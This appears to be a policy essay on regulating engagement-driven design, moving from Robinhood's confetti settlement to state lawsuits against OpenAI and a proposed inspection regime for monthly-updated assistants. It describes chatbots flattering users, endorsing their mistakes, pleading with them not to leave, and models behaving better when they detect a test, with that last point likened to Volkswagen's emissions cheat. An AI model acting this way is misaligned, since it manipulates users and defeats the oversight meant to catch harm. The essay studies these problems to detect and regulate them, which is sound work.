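OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a detector found 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of everyone else, it would correctly flag 1,350 people per million and wrongly flag 9,985, so about 88 percent of its alarms would be false. Some of the people wrongly flagged would be novelists, nurses and students writing about suicide.

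The response should therefore do little damage if the alarm is wrong. Offering a crisis line and no longer trying to prolong the conversation meets that standard, but locking the account does not, since it could leave a person who really is in danger with another automated refusal. Contacting a parent is more intrusive, and could put a teenager at risk if the parent is the source of the trouble. OpenAI has people review such alerts before it notifies parents, which seems right, though it means strangers read some very private messages.

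Some protections don't require a developer to identify vulnerable users. An age limit makes sense for a romantic story that an adult may reasonably want but a 13-year-old shouldn't get. But hardly anyone of any age benefits from a chatbot that pleads with them not to leave or endorses a dangerous mistake about medicine. If a developer removes that behavior for everyone, its mistakes in judging who is young or in distress will do less harm.

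## Supervising firms and enforcing the rules

Massachusetts filed its first complaint against Robinhood in December 2020. The company removed its confetti about 15 weeks later but did not agree to an order banning it until January 2024. Anyone who supervises AI assistants should want to know why Robinhood acted so long before the order, because an assistant can go through dozens of versions in three years.

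### What made Robinhood change

The table combines dates from the Massachusetts Securities Division's order with other events that could have influenced the company.

| Date | Event | Time since first complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 16, 2020 | Massachusetts files its first complaint | |
| January 28, 2021 | Robinhood stops customers from buying GameStop shares during a trading frenzy | 6 weeks |
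| March 23, 2021 | Robinhood announces a confidential filing to sell its own shares to the public | 14 weeks |
| March 31, 2021 | The confetti is gone | 15 weeks |
| April 5, 2021 | The scratch-off tickets are gone | 16 weeks |
| August 2021 | The SEC asks for public comment on digital engagement practices | 8 months |
| October 21, 2021 | Massachusetts amends its complaint | 10 months |
| January 2022 | The notifications linking to lists of stocks are gone | 13 months |
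| January 2024 | Robinhood settles for $7.5 million | 37 months |

The Division presents all these removals as following its complaint, and the order defines "the Complaint" as the amended version of October 2021. The confetti and scratch-off tickets were removed six months before that version, so only the first complaint could have prompted their removal.

Pressure from Massachusetts probably played some part in Robinhood's decision to remove its confetti animation, but the company had other reasons. The GameStop episode led to a congressional hearing in February 2021, and Robinhood was about to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to drop a feature that critics kept bringing up. It also removed the confetti nationwide, although Massachusetts had only about 4 percent of its accounts. That looks like a response to national publicity, though maintaining a separate app for one state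 would also have been inconvenient.

Robinhood may have started by removing the features that earned it the least. Confetti after a customer's first trade can't have earned it much. After dropping the confetti, Robinhood spent about nine more months sending new customers notifications that directed them to lists of stocks, and it kept the lists themselves even after the notifications ended.

The dates alone can't separate these causes. Robinhood's internal messages might, and a regulator settling a similar case could ask for a written account of why the firm removed each feature. I think crediting the complaint alone would be too generous to regulators, but a complaint that names particular features does seem able to get a firm to remove them long before a court rules, at least when the features are embarrassing and easy to give up.

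### The size of the fine

Robinhood's net revenue in 2023 was about $1.87 billion, so the $7.5 million fine equaled 0.4 percent of it, or about a day and a half's revenue. The fine also covered a 2021 data breach that exposed information about some 117,000 Massachusetts consumers. The order forbids Robinhood to deduct the fine from its taxes or recover the money from an insurer.

A fine this small is unlikely to deter a profitable design. If the disputed features had raised Robinhood's 2020 revenue of $959 million by 1 percent, they would have brought in $9.6 million that year, more than the fine. A firm that saw a one-in-three chance of getting caught would still expect to profit from the design unless the fine was more than three times its gain.

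The penalty for breaking the order is also weak. The Division can ask to have the settlement declared void and then reopen the original case, which would restart a dispute that had already taken three years. An order with a fixed daily penalty for each forbidden feature would be easier to enforce.

### Consultants, reviews and good practices

Under the order, Robinhood had 30 days to hire an independent compliance consultant acceptable to the Division. It had to submit the consultant's report within 90 days of the order and carry out the recommendations within another 45 days.

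The consultant had to attest that the lists carried their new notices, that messages about transactions contained no emojis, and that the tapping game and the general notifications about lists were gone. The order also bans confetti and games of chance, but it doesn't require a similar attestation about them.

The consultant also had to review Robinhood's policies on lists, interfaces and engagement features for customers with little or no trading experience. This review was potentially more useful because it went beyond the features that Massachusetts had named. But it concerned disclosures, educational materials and procedures, and the consultant did not have to measure how beginners traded. The order also called for only one report. If an AI assistant changes every month, a single report on it could be out of date before the developer has carried out the recommendations.

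Britain's FCA can examine a whole market without first accusing anyone. In a multi-firm review, it asks several companies for similar evidence and compares the answers. Its 2025 multi-firm review of trading apps found gaps in how firms tested the effects of their engagement features on customers. The FCA had found the same weakness earlier, when it asked firms for randomized tests and received none.

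A review like this can cover firms that no one has complained about, and it lets the regulator see which excuses are valid. If one company can measure how a notification affects beginners, its competitors can't easily call that impossible. But a review doesn't punish anyone, so it needs follow-up. The FCA can require a firm to pay for a report by an outside expert, and it can ask a named senior manager to attest that the firm has fixed a problem.

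International standards are weaker still. IOSCO set up a task force on retail investors in March 2020 and published good practices on digital engagement in May 2025, more than four years after the Massachusetts complaint. IOSCO's *Final Report* (2025) offers the practices as guidance to regulators and acknowledges there is no global standard. IOSCO can't fine a broker that ignores the practices, but they may save a small regulator some work, and they give a firm operating in several countries an idea of what to expect.

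### Inquiries, letters and private suits

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm before and after release, and how they enforce age limits.

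The FTC can issue such orders without accusing a company of breaking the law, so it doesn't have to prove harm before asking about the causes. But the process is slow. Its similar study of social media and video streaming companies began in December 2020 and produced a staff report in September 2024, a period in which an assistant updated monthly would have changed about 45 times.

State attorneys general moved faster. In August 2025, 44 of them warned AI companies about chatbots having sexual conversations with children (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*, 2025). In a second bipartisan letter that December, attorneys general demanded better quality control to address "sycophantic and delusional" outputs (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, 2025). They wanted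 companies to test for such outputs before release and let outside evaluators publish their findings without the company's approval.

A letter has no legal force, but a company that receives one can't easily claim later that it didn't know about the problem. Iowa joined both letters and sued OpenAI ten months after the second.

Private plaintiffs have also sued. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists seven suits in California state courts, with claims including wrongful death, product liability and negligence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more people sued there on October 14, 2026. A judge can handle many of these suits together, which is useful because the plaintiffs may need the same internal documents.

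These plaintiffs have to prove that the chatbot injured a particular person. Traders have such difficulty getting compensation because they must also prove individual harm. In three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts agree that ChatGPT is not a product, people harmed by a flattering assistant could be unable to use product liability law, which can make a seller pay for a defective product even if the seller was careful. They could still try to prove negligence.

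### The states' cases against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing of its dangers. It also objects to ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and switched on by default. Florida alleges that replies tailored to what users have revealed draw them into further engagement. The state wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which features went into production.

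Florida's claims against OpenAI and Sam Altman include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Public nuisance traditionally covers conduct that interferes with a right shared by everyone, such as polluting a river. Florida seeks up to $10,000 for each violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If the court counted a hundred misleading advertisements, OpenAI would owe at most $1 million, but if it counted a million misled users, the total could reach $10 billion.

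The case soon moved to federal court, and Florida asked to have it sent back (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, July 2026). By mid-September the judge had agreed (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). The dispute over which court should hear the case had lasted about as long as Robinhood took to remove its confetti. Two weeks later, Florida asked the state court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (*Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, Law360).

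Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception for making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. They point to sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent.

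Deception is probably the easiest theory for the states to prove. They can compare OpenAI's advertising with its internal records, much as the SEC did with Robinhood's statements about its revenue, and they usually don't have to show that a false claim injured a particular user. But a company that lost on this theory alone might comply by changing its advertising without changing the model.

A claim about design would address the model more directly. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) reports that Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act. It is difficult to show why OpenAI's models flatter people. In its account of the GPT-4o withdrawal, the company describes a training mistake, not a plan to create dependence. Records showing that OpenAI chose between versions by how often users came back would make the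 states' case much stronger.

OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and wanted industry-wide policies (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The company added that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity.

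The average can hide heavy use by a minority. If 95 percent of teenagers used ChatGPT for five minutes a day and the other 5 percent for three hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes. A minority of users did the heavy trading on British apps. A regulator should ask for the full distribution of time spent, and for what the heaviest users talk about.

OpenAI makes a better point about the industry, which is that an order against one company leaves its competitors free to copy the forbidden design. Robinhood's settlement left its competitors free in this way. Levy reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement and new child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, then quickly urged competitors to adopt similar measures. That settlement was also much larger than Robinhood's, at about 9 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue.

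More states have since sued OpenAI. Texas accuses it of releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California alleges that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims and developed models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). On November 17, Oregon announced a $2.035 billion action over child safety, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). These bring the number of states suing OpenAI to at least 12. The suits are too new to show whether courts will treat sycophancy itself as an unfair practice.

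### An inspection plan for an assistant that changes every month

Lawsuits deal with what a company did, often years earlier. A regulator that wants to catch a bad update within days needs routine access to the assistant and the developer's records. The plan below, which uses illustrative numbers, is one way to arrange that access.

| When | What happens | Who does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before each major version | A test with 2,000 secret questions, plus long conversations with simulated users, some of them vulnerable | Outside tester |
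| Before a change to standing instructions or memory | A shorter version of the test | Developer, which keeps the results |
| Every day after release | Scoring of 1,000 random conversations, plus 200 that are very long or show distress | Developer's software, with human checks |
| Every three months | A comparison of the experiment log with the versions that users received | Regulator |
| When results cross a preset limit | A return to the previous version within 24 hours | Developer |

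Urgent safety fixes should be exempt from testing in advance, as long as the developer tests them within a few days.

**Tests before release** can fail a good assistant by chance. Suppose the test has ten limits, and an assistant exactly at each limit has a 5 percent chance of exceeding it. If the results are independent, the chance of failing at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

The tester should therefore repeat any failed part with new questions. The chance of failing the same part twice is 0.25 percent for each limit, or about 2.5 percent across all ten.

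Unlimited retests would create the opposite problem, as they did with options approval. A bad version with a 10 percent chance of passing each test has a 65 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, but only a 19 percent chance if it gets one retest. After a second failure, the developer should have to change the model before trying again.

A harder problem is that current models can often tell test questions from real ones. Test questions often have an obvious trap, no typos and no earlier conversation. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will get a misleadingly good score.

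Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers planned the deception, but a language model could learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it.

An inspector can look for the same kind of discrepancy by replaying real conversations, with the users' permission. Suppose the assistant endorsed the user's mistake in 10 percent of 500 real conversations that each contained one. The inspector sends each conversation, up to the message containing the mistake, to the same version of the assistant in the test system. If the assistant endorses only 4 percent of the mistakes there, something about the test system has probably changed its behavior. The replay has to include the users' saved memories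 and settings, or their absence could explain the gap.

Daily sampling of real conversations avoids artificial questions and can detect a large change quickly. Suppose the assistant normally endorses 5 percent of users' mistakes, and an alarm goes off when the rate in a day's 1,000 relevant conversations exceeds 7.1 percent. If an update doubles the true rate to 10 percent, the alarm will almost certainly go off on the first day. False alarms should occur about once every year or two.

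Harm concentrated in a few users is much easier to miss. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, and the rate rises from 5 to 50 percent for them alone, the overall rate rises only to 5.9 percent. The alarm would then take more than two weeks on average to go off. The extra 200 conversations are meant to catch this. Even if only half of those conversations involved vulnerable users, endorsed mistakes would rise from about 10 a day to 55.

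Software has to do most of the scoring, but a scoring model trained on the same ratings as the assistant may give the assistant's flattery high scores, so people should rescore a small random sample without seeing the software's scores. The regulator should choose the sample using random numbers drawn after the developer has fixed the list of conversations. The developer should remove names and other identifying details before anyone outside the company reads them.

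**Experiment logs** are useful only if they are complete. A developer might leave out a version that kept users talking but gave worse advice. If the developer labels each conversation with the version that produced it, an inspector can check those labels against the log. The inspector would need training records to find versions that never reached users.

**Outside testers** may go easy on a developer that can choose whether to hire them again. Robinhood hired its own consultant, although Massachusetts could object to the choice. It would be safer for the regulator to assign the tester and set the fee, which the developer would pay. Testers should also open ordinary accounts without telling the developer, to check that the public gets the version they tested. The developer can see any secret test question sent through its servers, so testers should use each one only once.

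**Withdrawal triggers** work best if the regulator and developer agree on them before release. Otherwise they could spend days arguing about the evidence while people keep using the assistant. The developer also has to keep the previous version ready to run. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, so the deadline in the table is realistic for a large company. Restoring the older version may be the wrong remedy if it has a serious security flaw, and the plan should then allow a temporary restriction on the affected feature instead.

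A regulator that orders a firm to withdraw a model should expect users to protest, particularly those who treat the assistant as a friend. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company brought the old model back for paying users within days.
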